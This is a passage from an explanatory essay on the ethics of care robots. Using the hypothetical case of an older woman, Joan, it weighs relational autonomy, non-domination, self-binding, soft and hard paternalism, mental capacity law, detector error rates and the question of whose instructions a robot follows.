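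The findings support the relational view only weakly. No comparison group received the visitors and attention without the robot, so the study can't separate the robot's effect from that of company. Vallès-Peris and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond to being studied (the Hawthorne effect), but they regard the extra attention as part of what a theory of autonomy should explain. Two of the three researchers also belonged to the team of roboticists. Some patients may also have been describing something other than autonomy. One 86-year-old woman, asked whether she would like to go on eating with the robot, said yes, "with all these people", so she seems to have wanted company more than control.

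Another worry is that people with few options learn to be content with them, which philosophers call adaptive preference. One patient, a 74-year-old man who couldn't lift a half-full water bottle, said that what mattered to him about being fed was that the person feeding him was comfortable. This may be a generous and realistic view from someone who knows how much he relies on care, or he may have learned to want less because of his circumstances. It's impossible to tell which from the interview, and a purely relational account of autonomy might not settle it either, since people can become content in both supportive and stifling relationships.

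Joan's robot won't come with an engineer, a nurse and a psychologist. Her daughter might even visit less, because she can look in through the robot's camera. If relational theorists are right, an assessor should count Joan's visits and phone calls before the robot arrives and again six months later.

### Interference and the power to interfere

Joan could know exactly what she wants to do and have plenty of support, and other people could still stop her from doing it. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1958) defined negative liberty as the area within which a person can act without others obstructing her. Positive liberty is being one's own master, and it concerns who or what controls a person's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* compares negative liberty to the number of doors open to someone, and positive liberty to going through the right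 doors for the right reasons.

For Berlin, only human beings can take away someone's negative liberty. Being unable to jump ten feet in the air doesn't make a person unfree. A cupboard door that sticks doesn't make Joan less free either, but a lock may if other people arranged it, even if a machine turns the key. Berlin described coercion as deliberate, but allowed that people can oppress someone indirectly and without meaning to. Those people could include a programmer who has never heard of Joan.

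Whether the locked cupboard limits Joan's freedom then depends on who is keeping the biscuits from her. If her own instruction is all that keeps it shut, arguably no other person is interfering, but if her daughter has the code and won't use it, her daughter clearly is. Positive liberty doesn't settle the question, because Joan was trying to be her own master on both days.

Berlin noticed that people could have a lot of negative liberty under a despot, since it depends on how far someone interferes with them, not on who is in charge, and a liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects alone. Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit think this view of freedom misses something important. For Pettit, freedom is non-domination: nobody has the power to interfere with a person's choices arbitrarily, meaning at their own discretion and without regard to her interests and opinions. A slave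 whose kindly master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start tomorrow. Interference that doesn't come from this kind of unchecked power is not domination.

Now suppose that Joan never asked for a lock, and that her robot has never refused her anything. Her daughter could add a lock from her phone, and the manufacturer could add one in an update. As long as neither does, Joan has complete negative liberty over her biscuits. On Pettit's account she is unfree, because she eats them only as long as other people let her. Her freedom, on his account, depends on who can change the robot's settings as well as on how the robot behaves.

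One objection to Pettit's account is that almost anybody could interfere with almost anybody. If Joan is unfree because her neighbour could break in and steal the biscuits, then nobody is free. Pettit's defenders can reply that the law restrains the neighbour, and Joan can call the police, while perhaps nothing restrains a person who has the password. Someone who prefers negative liberty might answer that only likely interference matters, and that a loving daughter is unlikely to lock up her mother's food. But that could change after a fall, a quarrel or the sale of the company, and Joan would have no say in it. Pettit's account is therefore more useful to an assessor. To find out who could interfere, an assessor needs a list of who can change the settings, because a year of clean records shows only that nobody has interfered so far.

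Assessing non-domination also means looking beyond one user and one robot to other people and organisations. Records collected at home could give doctors and relatives more occasions to step in. Companies that supply the robots could gain influence over what counts as good care, leaving public health services with less. Visitors might watch what they say in front of the camera.

Domination does not always come from a particular person. In a care home that planned its mornings around robots that dress people, residents would lose their say over when and how they get dressed, and might find nobody to blame. Pettit's account covers only domination by people and organisations, so this kind requires a broader theory in which social structures can also dominate. These harms are mostly hypothetical, because few such robots have got beyond trials.

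### Binding a later self

The accounts differ on Tuesday night partly because "autonomy" covers two values, which the philosopher David Enoch calls nonalienation and sovereignty. Nonalienation is, roughly, living in line with one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty is having the say over one's own life. Frankfurt's and Christman's tests are mainly about nonalienation, and they could favour keeping the cupboard shut. If sovereignty matters more, it is hard to justify refusing a competent woman who asks for her own biscuits. But sovereignty doesn't completely settle the matter, since she was also exercising it on Sunday.

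There is a good case for letting Joan bind herself. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive, and few people think they wronged him by ignoring his orders to untie him. If Joan can't bind herself, she can only make resolutions and hope to keep them. Being able to carry out a plan is part of running one's own life, and a manufacturer that refused to offer the lock would be deciding for her that she can't have this help.

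However, Ulysses was in danger of death, and only until his ship had passed, whereas Joan risks a stomach ache and her instruction has no end date. By Tuesday she may also know something she didn't know on Sunday, such as that she has missed supper, or that her sister has come to stay and would like a biscuit with her tea. Other people could also misuse the arrangement. Her daughter might talk her into the instruction when Joan was feeling low and then hold her to it for years.

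In his essay, Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good may sometimes benefit them. He attacked the further claim that they aren't being coerced at all, because their "real" self has chosen it even while they struggle against it, and called this a "monstrous impersonation". Joan's case isn't as bad, because she really did ask the robot on Sunday not to give her biscuits. But a robot that told her she didn't really want them would be making the mistake Berlin described. It would be more honest for the robot to remind her of her request and ask whether she wants to change it.

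A delay would address much of the concern on both sides. The robot could remind Joan of Sunday's instruction, wait ten minutes, and then open the cupboard if she still wanted it to. Formosa gives a similar example of a robot that holds back a command given in strong emotion, but that robot has to judge the user's state of mind. Joan could instead choose the length of the delay when she set up the lock, and the instruction could lapse after a month unless she renewed it. The delay will fail if her craving outlasts it, a risk that comes with leaving her the final say. A lock she couldn't release at all would need the stronger justification required for overriding someone for her own good.

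### Sovereignty instead of autonomy

In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) propose that designers of assistive technology stop aiming for autonomy. They analysed 90 papers about technology and disabled people's social lives, selected from 605 published between 2011 and 2025, and found that researchers often used "autonomy" to mean doing things without help. In one example, a smartwatch system meant to make children more autonomous reduced their parents' involvement even when the children preferred to have their parents involved.

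Their alternative is relational sovereignty, a disabled person's recognised authority to decide when to act independently and when to rely on others, and on what terms. This authority is "recognised" if other people and the surrounding systems uphold her decisions. It includes the authority to say what counts as success, so if Joan considers a slow morning a good one, a robot that rates her by how many steps she takes is using the wrong measure. Jang and colleagues want designers to ask "Do they get to decide?" instead of "Can they do it?"

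They classify arrangements by whether the person acts with direct human help, and by whether her authority is recognised or only conditional. Joan's household could supply an example of each combination:

| | Other people set the terms | Joan sets the terms and others uphold them |
|---|---|---|
| **Without human help** | A care company replaces the carer she liked with the robot | She has the robot fetch things so that she can have her mornings to herself |
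| **With human help** | Her daughter decides when she may have biscuits | She asks her daughter to keep the code to the cupboard, and can have it back whenever she likes |

In this scheme, people are dependent when they lack power over the terms of the help they rely on. Someone can therefore rely on other people all day without being dependent, or be dependent while alone with a machine.

The scheme corrects the mistake of measuring only independence. A designer who did that would count replacing Joan's carer with the robot as progress, even if Joan had wanted the carer to stay. Like Pettit's account, the scheme also draws attention to who holds the power.

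But sovereignty is less of a replacement for autonomy than the title suggests. Enoch's *Autonomy as Non-alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022) already treats sovereignty as a kind of autonomy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes political autonomy as having one's decisions respected and heeded. Jang and colleagues mainly object to using "autonomy" to mean independence, and designers could stop using it that way without giving up the word.

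The evidence is also limited. Jang and colleagues favoured papers that discussed independence and interdependence, so their review can't show how common the tension is across the field. The papers they covered were in English, from computing venues, and mostly by researchers in richer countries. They also didn't test whether designs based on sovereignty serve people better.

The hospital trial doesn't fit the scheme neatly either. The patients set almost none of the terms of their meals, which would suggest dependence, yet they were delighted. The novelty and the visitors may explain this, or people may be able to value an arrangement they don't control, at least when it lasts only five days.

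Sovereignty rules out leaving the decision about the biscuits to Joan's daughter or the manufacturer, which matters a good deal, but it would not settle what to do about them either. Joan gave both instructions, so a designer who accepts her authority still needs something like Frankfurt's test, or a rule Joan chose in advance, to work out what she has decided.

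## Deciding whether a robot may override someone for their own good

Joan asked for the lock on her biscuits, at least on Sunday, but she has never asked anyone to keep her off the kitchen chair. If the robot warns her that the chair wobbles, and she says she'll be careful and starts to climb, the robot can stop her only by overriding her, and the only reason to do so is her own good.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) defends what philosophers now call the harm principle, which says that people may use force or social pressure to control a sane adult only to prevent harm to others. The adult's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Under this principle, a robot may turn off Joan's bath before it floods the flat below, but it may not hold her back from the chair, because she is the only person likely to get hurt.

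Mill wanted people to do more for one another's good, but in *On Liberty* he limits them to persuasion and rules out "whips and scourges", including metaphorical ones. A robot that scolded Joan until she gave up on the jar might come close to that limit without touching her.

### The unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty*, Mill considers a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back. Mill argues that this doesn't really infringe the man's liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if an accident is only possible, not certain, only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so other people should warn him but not stop him. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

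Mill would nearly always just warn Joan about her climb. She might fall, but she probably won't, and she knows better than anyone how much she wants the jar. But if the robot saw that a chair leg had cracked right through and Joan, without her hearing aid, couldn't hear the warning, it could hold her for as long as it took to show her the leg.

Mill also thinks the law may require warning labels on poison, because no buyer could want to be unaware of the danger. This argument supports the robot's first warning about the chair better than its fortieth, since by then Joan knows about the risk.

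John Stuart Mill's argument about taxing alcohol also applies to robots that refuse to help. He argued that a tax meant only to make alcohol harder to get differs from a ban only in degree, and that it is a ban for anyone who can't afford the higher price. Similarly, if Joan can't get up one day, a robot's refusal to bring her the salt amounts to a ban.

Critics have found Mill too optimistic about how well people judge their own interests. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that people act on passing desires and inner compulsions, and that others can manipulate them without their noticing. A sane person can therefore make a choice that isn't fully her own.

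### Soft and hard paternalism

Joel Feinberg developed Mill's exceptions into a theory. As Arneson (1980) reports in *Mill versus Paternalism*, Feinberg held that the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when it must step in briefly to find out whether their conduct is voluntary. This view is called soft paternalism, while hard paternalism also allows interference with informed, voluntary choices.

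The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the difference between soft and hard paternalism by changing Mill's example. The man at the bridge speaks only Japanese, and nobody there can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would hold him back until it was clear whether he understood. If he did understand and wanted to die, the soft paternalist would have to let him go, but a hard paternalist might still stop him.

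To follow the soft rule in Joan's kitchen, a robot could pause in front of the chair and tell her about the wobble, but it has to move away once she says she still wants to climb. If it keeps asking until she changes her answer, that is hard paternalism, even if it asks politely.

The encyclopedia also distinguishes mistakes about facts from disagreements about values. Someone who jumps from a window because he expects to float is mistaken about the facts. But if he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, a paternalist who restrains him is overruling his values. Similarly, the robot can correct Joan if she wrongly thinks the chair is sturdy, but not if she thinks a small risk of falling is better than living like an invalid, because that is a value judgment.

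Joan's daughter could still argue that restraint protects her mother's autonomy in the long run. A broken hip might put Joan in a care home, where other people would make many of her decisions. Mill himself thought the law shouldn't enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, since he would be using his freedom to give it up. But the slave is certain to lose his liberty, whereas Joan accepts a small chance of losing part of hers. If a small chance justified restraint, the robot could also keep her away from the stairs, the bath and the garden.

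### Conly's defence of coercion

Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2013) defends a much more interventionist position. Conly starts from psychological research showing that people make predictable errors, such as underestimating risks to themselves and giving too much weight to the present. Information often doesn't correct these errors; most smokers, for example, know that cigarettes are harmful. Conly therefore thinks that governments may sometimes forbid a harmful choice, and would ban cigarettes.

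For Conly, the aim of overriding people is to help them reach their own goals, such as a long and healthy life, rather than to give them new ones. Conly also requires that the measure serve the person's own long-term ends, that it work, that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and that it be the most efficient way to prevent the harm.

Joan's daughter could make good use of this. Joan wants to keep living at home, and a fall could end that. Older people may overestimate their balance, and the warnings haven't worked.

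One objection is that the people who design a ban have biases too. Conly can answer that they decide calmly, with evidence in front of them and without the temptation to smoke. A robot's designers also make their decisions away from Joan's kitchen, but they have never met her, and they have interests of their own, such as avoiding lawsuits.

Another reply is that a legislature can be fairly confident about what smokers want in the long run, because nearly everyone wants to avoid lung cancer, but it is harder to know how Joan weighs a safe old age against being able to reach her own top shelf.

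A Kantian would object even if the designers knew all this, because overruling an adult's decision treats her as a means to her own good. If being respected is part of a good life, the restraint may also leave Joan worse off, even on a day when it saves her from a fall. Conly thinks we overrate this kind of respect. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope also defends hard paternalism. The standard objections he lists include that people develop by making their own choices, that hard paternalism is a slippery slope, and that each person is the best judge of her own interests. Pope thinks hard paternalism can be justified despite these objections if it meets seven conditions.

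Conly's argument for banning cigarettes is about laws, which apply to millions of people. A robot that grips Joan's sleeve is deciding about one woman and one climb, and statistics about older people's falls don't show that this climb would defeat her aims. Someone could support a cigarette ban and still think a household robot should go no further than soft paternalism. That seems the better rule unless Joan asks for something stricter.

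### Capacity as the threshold

Soft paternalism requires a way to tell whether a choice is voluntary. Courts and doctors usually ask whether the person has decision-making capacity, meaning the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision.

In England and Wales, the main law is the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which presumes that every adult has capacity. A person lacks capacity for a given decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, even a temporary one, leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her choice. Before treating someone as unable to decide, others must take all practicable steps to help her decide. An unwise decision doesn't by itself show that she lacks capacity.

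So Joan can't fail the test merely by being eighty-one or by climbing on a chair. She might fail it on a morning when an infection has left her delirious, and pass it again by the weekend. She might also be able to decide whether to climb on the chair on a day when she couldn't decide whether to sell her flat. A setting that marks her as "confused" for every purpose until someone changes it would be wrong, because her ability to decide can change within days and can differ from one decision to another.

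Even when someone lacks capacity, others must act in her best interests and consider less restrictive ways of helping. To restrain her, a carer must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to her, and the restraint must be proportionate to how likely and how serious the harm is. Restraint under the Act includes restricting a person's movement even if she doesn't resist, so a carer who had the robot block the kitchen door would probably be restraining Joan. It is hard to see how a product team could form a reasonable belief, while writing the software, about her state of mind on a particular day three years later.

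Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. This includes the power to make decisions that the law upholds, and states must give disabled people the support they need to use it. In a 2014 comment, the committee that monitors the convention concluded that states may not take this power away because of a person's poor decision-making skills, whether real or perceived. It wants people to get help making their own decisions instead of having others decide for them. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee says others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences instead of on her best interests.

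Suppose Joan later had dementia and couldn't weigh the risk of a fall. Under the Act, a carer could stop her from climbing if that was in her best interests. On the committee's reading, the carer would have to ask what Joan wanted, and perhaps what she had always said about climbing on chairs and about hospitals. The two approaches will often lead to the same decision, but not if Joan insists on climbing and has been stubborn about it all her life.

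The committee's approach protects people from losing their rights because of a test that others may administer badly. Its critics answer that some people can't reach a decision even with excellent support, and that a person's will and preferences can conflict. For example, a woman who walks out into the snow in her nightdress at three in the morning wants to go out, but presumably also wants to live. The committee's comment doesn't bind courts as the Act does, and the United Kingdom has kept the Act since ratifying the convention.

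A designer can partly satisfy both by putting support first. The robot could explain the risk again in simpler words, show Joan a picture of the loose leg, or call a friend to talk it over with her. It shouldn't be the one to conclude that she lacks capacity. If her behaviour changes suddenly, it can tell someone who can visit her, under an arrangement she agreed to while she was well.

### Knives in a drawer

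The same action can call for opposite responses depending on who does it, as Sharkey and Sharkey show in *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*. If an older person opens a drawer full of sharp kitchen knives, it would be wrong for a carer to leap on her and hold her back, but doing so may be a duty if she has a diagnosis of severe suicidal tendencies. If she has dementia but manages at home, even a warning could be inappropriate and irritating. If a young child opens the drawer, the carer should take the knives and put them out of reach.

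Recognising a hand, a drawer and a knife therefore isn't enough for a robot to decide what to do. In the case of the suicidal woman, the deciding fact is in her medical record, which may be out of date. Sharkey and Sharkey also doubted that robots could read intentions well enough. In their example, a human carer can guess why a child is piling up blocks under a window handle, but a robot can't. Software has improved much since they wrote, so an assessor should test how well the particular robot reads intentions. Even a robot that correctly guessed that Joan was going to chop onions would still need to know whether anyone had a reason to stop her.

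Restraining children needs less justification than restraining adults. Mill excluded children from the harm principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the burden of proof is on anyone who objects to paternalism towards a child, whereas anyone who wants to treat an adult of sound mind paternalistically has to justify doing so. Liedo gives the example of parents who make a child wear a bicycle helmet. Parents can also make a child practise reading, which interferes with her now but will leave her better able to run her life.

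This doesn't mean a robot may always override a child. Sharkey and Sharkey stress that children need to explore to develop normally, so a robot that stopped every climb could harm a child's development. With adults, they worry more about legal protection. Carers can restrict a vulnerable person's liberty in some circumstances, but they must follow legal procedures, and a robot could impose the same restrictions unnoticed without following any. If a designer copies a child-safety feature into a robot for older people, the robot still restrains its user, but the original reason for the restraint, that the user is a growing child, no longer applies.

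### Does it matter that a robot does it?

Suppose that stopping someone would be right if a person did it. It may seem obvious that a robot could do it instead, provided that it acted in the same way. Ho (2021), in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, calls this the equivalence thesis and argues against it. Ho is discussing robots that act without human direction and aren't persons, meaning that they have no feelings, consciousness or sense of self. The argument runs roughly as follows:

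1. People are by default in relationships with one another, even as strangers, and expect goodwill from one another.
2. These relationships give a person a reason to show care for someone in trouble, and this can count in favour of helping her even against her wishes.
3. A robot with no emotions or will isn't a party to such relationships.
4. So a person can have a reason to intervene that a robot lacks.
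5. So, other things being equal, paternalism is easier to justify when a person does it.

Ho calls the extra reason "human-relative" and draws on P. F. Strawson's work on resentment and gratitude. In the main example, Tom is seriously ill and in great pain, and has decided after careful thought to kill himself. In one version, robots stop him. In the other, a passer-by called Rachel tries to talk him out of it, fails, and stops him. Ho supposes that both interventions are justified but finds the robots' more awful. Tom can resent Rachel for not respecting him, and she can explain that she meant no disrespect. Resenting the robots is pointless because they had no attitude towards him.

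Caring about someone seems a weak justification for interfering with them. In Ho's example, Jane has fallen on some stairs and tells a stranger, Charlie, that she can get up by herself. Charlie may still have a reason to show concern, and Ho thinks he could ask her again. But Ho accepts that pulling her up would be less appropriate once she had refused. Goodwill therefore gives Charlie a reason to stay and ask, but not a reason to use force. It might equally give Rachel a reason to respect Tom's decision.

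The point about resentment could also support the opposite view. Tom might find it easier to be stopped by a machine than by a stranger who looked him in the face and decided that she knew better. Ho also agrees that Tom can properly resent the people who designed or deployed the robots, though they are harder to reach than Rachel. People do seem to care who is behind a robot. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, found that users' preferences depended partly on their trust in a third-party operator.

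This invites the objection that what looks like robot paternalism is really people acting through robots. If Joan's daughter sets the robot to block the chair, perhaps she is expressing her love through it. Ho answers with the example of a father who buys the best care robot available and leaves it to bring up his daughter. She could reasonably feel that he doesn't love her enough. That is a good reason not to replace a parent with a robot, but it doesn't show that the father's reasons for keeping her away from a hot stove no longer apply when the robot does it.

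A harder test for Ho compares two cases in which the same arm grips Joan's sleeve with the same force. In one, software moves the arm, and in the other, a company operator in a distant office does. On Ho's account, the operator has the extra reason because he is a person, but Joan would have good grounds for thinking that this makes very little difference.

Ho's argument therefore supports a modest preference for people over robots when both are available and equally able, which is all Ho claims. Ho allows that a robot's intervention could be more justifiable if the robot did the job better or the job was dangerous for people. Liedo reads Ho as saying that paternalism is permissible only within the right kind of relationship, and draws the much stronger conclusion that robots like ROB-IN should never act paternalistically on their own.

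Liedo's other reasons support that conclusion better. ROB-IN's users are competent, and relatives and health workers remain involved, so the robot doesn't need to settle conflicts between well-being and autonomy. Liedo does allow the robot to play a part in paternalism that people direct and answer for. On this view, someone who loses capacity is no longer a suitable user. But the plan also needs to cover what the robot does when that happens, because it will still be in Joan's kitchen when she wakes up delirious.

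Ho also argues that a robot would be meddling if it told people off for being inconsiderate, because nobody can be inconsiderate to a robot. If a couple argue loudly in a shopping centre, a passer-by may tell them off because they are being inconsiderate to her, but a robot sent out to do the shopping may not. Designers can apply this at once by letting Joan's robot tell her that the chair wobbles, but not that she ought to be ashamed of herself.

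### Paternalism towards disabled people

The arguments so far assume that the people who judge Joan's choices understand her accurately. In *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) doubt that such people usually do. They define ableist paternalism as well-meant interference based on the mistaken assumption that disabled people need helping, saving or tutoring just because they are disabled. Examples include giving unwanted help, treating disabled adults like children, and dismissing what they say they want.

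Ghosh and colleagues give the example of María, who lives alone and has had a stroke that affected her memory, vision and balance. She refuses to have a nurse or move to assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives several hours away, offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts, but she dislikes the idea. Ghosh and colleagues consider the robot's presence paternalistic if Matthew imposes it, and every alert paternalistic if María hasn't consented to it. They want mother and son to decide together, but leave open what should happen if the two can't agree.

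The soft paternalist has an answer for part of this. María's memory problems are a reason to check whether she can decide about the robot, with support. If she can, she may refuse it, even though she might have another stroke. (How much weight Matthew's own wishes deserve is a question about who commands the robot.)

Ghosh and colleagues call paternalism "robot-mediated" because people's design decisions shape what a robot does. They define it as a robot's involvement in an action intended to benefit a user who either doesn't know the action's purpose or doesn't want the action. Unlike Dworkin's definition, theirs doesn't require interference with liberty, so it covers a robot that quietly collects information about Joan's routines for her own good. It would also cover a robot that helped her daughter hide a surprise birthday cake. An action that fits the definition therefore deserves a closer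 look but isn't necessarily wrong.

They propose looking for the problem at three levels: inequalities of power among the people involved, the design process, and the robot's behaviour towards the user. For Joan's robot, that could mean an insurer that pays only if falls decrease, a design team with nobody over sixty, and the robot's grip on her sleeve. An assessor who watched only the robot would miss the first two. Sometimes a product is based on a wrong idea of what people need. Ghosh and colleagues cite stair-climbing wheelchairs, which are impressive but impractical and leave buildings as inaccessible as before.

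They accept that good care for someone with dementia may sometimes mean overriding a decision. They planned a checklist of questions for designers rather than universal rules, and the paper reports no trial of it. A later paper, *Disability Justice in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), discusses paternalism alongside autonomy and care, and *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to their users, cites both papers. The term "disability justice" comes from disabled activists in the United States who see ableism as linked to racism and other kinds of oppression, and who value people's reliance on one another. It shifts a designer's attention from whether the robot is kind to Joan to whether people like her had any power to decide its purpose.

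One way to check for this prejudice is to ask whether the robot would stop a forty-year-old from standing on the same chair. If it wouldn't, someone should be able to justify the difference with a fact about Joan's risk, such as her measured unsteadiness, rather than the label "elderly user". But a higher risk of falling doesn't show whether she is able to decide for herself.

### When the detector is wrong

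So far we have assumed that the robot knows when Joan is in danger. A real robot has to predict this, and its errors can change whether it may override her. The following figures are invented.

Suppose Joan climbs on the chair 1,000 times, and 2 of those climbs would end in a fall. A detector is right about 95% of the climbs that would end in a fall and 95% of those that wouldn't. If the robot restrains her at every alarm, and restraint always works, it prevents about 2 falls (0.95 × 2 = 1.9) and restrains her needlessly about 50 times (0.05 × 998 = 49.9). Only about 4% of the restraints prevent a fall, even though the detector is 95% accurate, because safe climbs are so much more common than falls.

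If Joan climbs three times a week, 1,000 climbs take more than six years. Over that time, the robot would restrain her needlessly fifty times, or about eight times a year, and prevent two falls, either of which might break a hip. Some people would accept that trade-off and others would hate it, and no improvement in the detector can tell the robot which kind of person Joan is. She has to judge whether the risk is worth it, which was Mill's point about the bridge.

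The calculation also assumed that restraint never hurts her. If 1 restraint in 27 caused a fall, the robot would cause about as many falls as it prevented.

The balance is different if the robot only warns Joan. The same detector would give about 50 needless warnings, each irritating her for a moment, and 2 useful ones. If she heeded half of the warnings, the robot would prevent about one fall. The warnings are worth having if she can mute them, though someone who hears 25 false alarms for every true one may stop listening.

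Stepping into traffic changes it more. Suppose the robot reacts only when Joan steps off the kerb in front of a close, fast car, and that 600 of every 1,000 such steps would end in a collision. The table compares this case with the chair and with a robot that watches every ordinary crossing.

| Invented situation, 1,000 times each | Would end in harm | Robot catches | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
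|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing on the chair | 2 | 1.9 | 49.9 | 4% |
| Stepping in front of a close, fast car | 600 | 570 | 20 | 97% |
| Ordinary road crossings | 1 | 0.95 | 49.95 | 2% |

Restraining Joan is easy to defend when she is about to step in front of a car. The alarm is almost always right, the harm could be death, and the hold lasts a couple of seconds. She almost certainly hasn't seen the car, so stopping her does what she would want, as with the man on the bridge. But the same arm and detector would be a menace at ordinary crossings, where the robot would grab her about fifty times for each collision it prevented and might leave her standing in the road. A manufacturer that asks for permission to restrain people "near traffic" should have to specify whether it means only in front of an oncoming car or at any crossing.

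### Questions for an assessor

When the user hasn't agreed to an intervention, an assessor can take these questions in order.

1. **Would her action seriously harm someone else?** If so, the case isn't purely paternalistic, and the harm principle may allow interference. The assessor should still check that the danger to others is real and isn't an excuse for controlling her.
2. **Can she make this decision, now, with support?** The answer should come from a person who knows her or can assess her, and it should be recent. Her age, her diagnosis and the oddness of her choice don't settle it.
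3. **Does she know the relevant facts?** If she doesn't, the robot should tell her, and may hold her briefly only if the danger is immediate and there is no time to explain. If she can decide and does know, the robot shouldn't override her for her own good, and the remaining questions concern only what it may do short of that.
4. **How bad is the likely harm?** A bruise can't justify what a speeding car might. The assessor should count the harm of the intervention too, including fear and humiliation.
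5. **What can she or anyone else reverse afterwards?** A refused biscuit can arrive ten minutes late, but nobody can undo a broken wrist, whether it came from the fall or from the gripper.
6. **How often is the robot right, at the rate at which this danger really occurs?** An accuracy figure isn't enough. The assessor needs the number of needless interventions for each harm prevented, from people like the user in homes like hers.
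7. **Would something milder do?** For the woman on the chair, the robot can offer to fetch the jar.

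## Settling whose instructions the robot follows

The robot can offer to fetch the jar only if nobody has told it not to. Suppose the jar holds pickled herring, and Joan's doctor wants her to eat less salt. Her daughter, who paid for the robot and holds the account, has used the phone app to stop it from bringing salty food. The manufacturer has programmed the robot to follow the account holder when two people disagree, so when Joan asks for the herring, the robot doesn't bring it.

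A human being controls this robot whether or not it brings the herring, so a manufacturer could keep a promise of "human control" in either case. Joan can't tell from that promise whether she will get her lunch.

### Who could hold which settings

Control over a robot includes the powers to give it an order now, change how it will behave later, look through its camera, and steer its arm remotely. A good reason to give someone one of these powers may not justify giving them another.

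Joan has the strongest claim to give the robot most of its instructions, because it is her kitchen and her lunch. If she finds the menus too difficult, her daughter can help by pressing the buttons while Joan decides what to tell the robot.

Joan's daughter could manage the reminder schedule, the camera view and the fall alerts, because she knows her mother and will be the one driving over in the middle of the night. She also has her own interests, as does Matthew, the son in Ghosh and colleagues' example whose mother disliked the idea of a monitoring robot. Both may lose sleep and working days to worry. That entitles them to decide what they will pay for and how often they will visit, but not what their mothers eat. Even these decisions can become pressure. If the daughter threatens to stop visiting unless the camera stays on, Joan's agreement to it means little.

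The doctor could supply the dose and timing of Joan's tablets, since a mistake in either could hurt her and she can't easily check for one herself. The doctor could also see whether she takes them. But a doctor can't order a competent patient to take a tablet or avoid the herring. If the robot enforced the doctor's advice, it would give the doctor a power over Joan that doctors don't otherwise have.

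The manufacturer has a good claim to set the limits on speed and grip force, because it has test results and Joan has no safe way to find out how hard a grip is too hard. These limits also restrict the robot rather than Joan. But the manufacturer could use the same connection to send a gentler grip setting or to lock the cupboard, and non-domination rules out that kind of unchecked power.

### Does it matter who owns the robot?

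In Joan's case the manufacturer sided with the owner, and many people would agree. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, which drew 325 responses to two stories. Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic, is too frail to fetch things herself. Her doctor has advised her to quit drinking, but she tells her care robot to bring her a drink. Jack is 42 and severely obese, and a stroke has left him unable to move his right side. His doctor has recommended a healthy diet, but he tells his robot to bring him junk food.

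In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it. If someone else owned it, fewer than half did. Almost half of those who said a patient's own robot should always obey said a robot owned by someone else should never obey. But when asked directly whether ownership should affect the robot's decision, respondents split evenly. These results needn't conflict, since everyone who switched from "always" to "never" could have been in the half who thought ownership should matter.

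One respondent wrote that people should be able to do what they like with their property. This principle helps Emma only if she bought the robot, because if her son bought it, he could have it keep the drink from her. But owning a thing doesn't usually bring authority over the person who lives with it. A landlord, for example, can't normally walk in on a tenant.

Respondents may have been thinking of consent, which is a better reason than payment. The hospital lends Emma the robot as part of her treatment, and she may have accepted it on those terms, in which case the hospital's authority comes from her agreement. An assessor should therefore ask what Joan agreed to when the robot arrived, and give less weight to who paid for it.

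The poll seems to have drawn on whoever chose to answer, so it can't tell us what people in Emma's position think. It also leaves out what happens after a refusal. Emma has to go without, but Joan can still reach the herring by climbing on the chair, which is what everyone wanted to prevent. (Whether a robot should refuse harmful orders at all is a matter for the design of refusals.)

Some respondents looked for a compromise. One suggested a robot that would refuse once or twice, with some caring words, and then obey. Another wanted the patient and the doctor to go through the programming together. The second idea is better for Joan, because she could object before she was hungry.

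### What older people and carers want

Heather Draper and Tom Sorell put similar disputes to focus groups of older people and carers in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Participants favoured persuasion and compromise, and thought it useful to agree on terms before the robot arrived. They tended to think that the older person's autonomy should often but not always take priority.

For their Polish survey, *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, Tobis, Piasek-Skupna and colleagues (2023) introduced a robot called TIAGo to 48 older adults from day care units and 53 professional carers, some of them still students. After 60 to 90 minutes with the robot, both groups rated a list of statements from 1 to 5. The statement that the older person should have control over the robot averaged 4.6 among older adults and 4.2 among carers. The averages were the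 same for letting older people choose which functions to use and disable the rest.

Carers largely accepted the older person's control, though a little less strongly than the older adults did. But the older adults were also keener than the carers for the robot to tell a relative or carer about their behaviour or health problems (4.7 against 4.4). These two preferences conflict if, for example, someone falls and doesn't want their daughter told, and the questionnaire didn't cover which should take priority. The respondents were also a convenience sample, and the older group rated most of the statements higher, so part of the gap may be general enthusiasm for the robot.

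### How an outsider affects the sense of control

A person's sense of agency, her experience of causing and controlling what happens, may also depend on who is in charge. For *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Claire Yang and three colleagues at the University of Washington recruited 21 people, 18 women and 3 men, all aged 18 to 34. The participants watched a video of a Stretch robot and read about four ways of running it:

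- The user steers it herself.
- The user teaches it by demonstration, and it then works by itself.
- A professional operator steers it remotely.
- It works by itself on the manufacturer's program.

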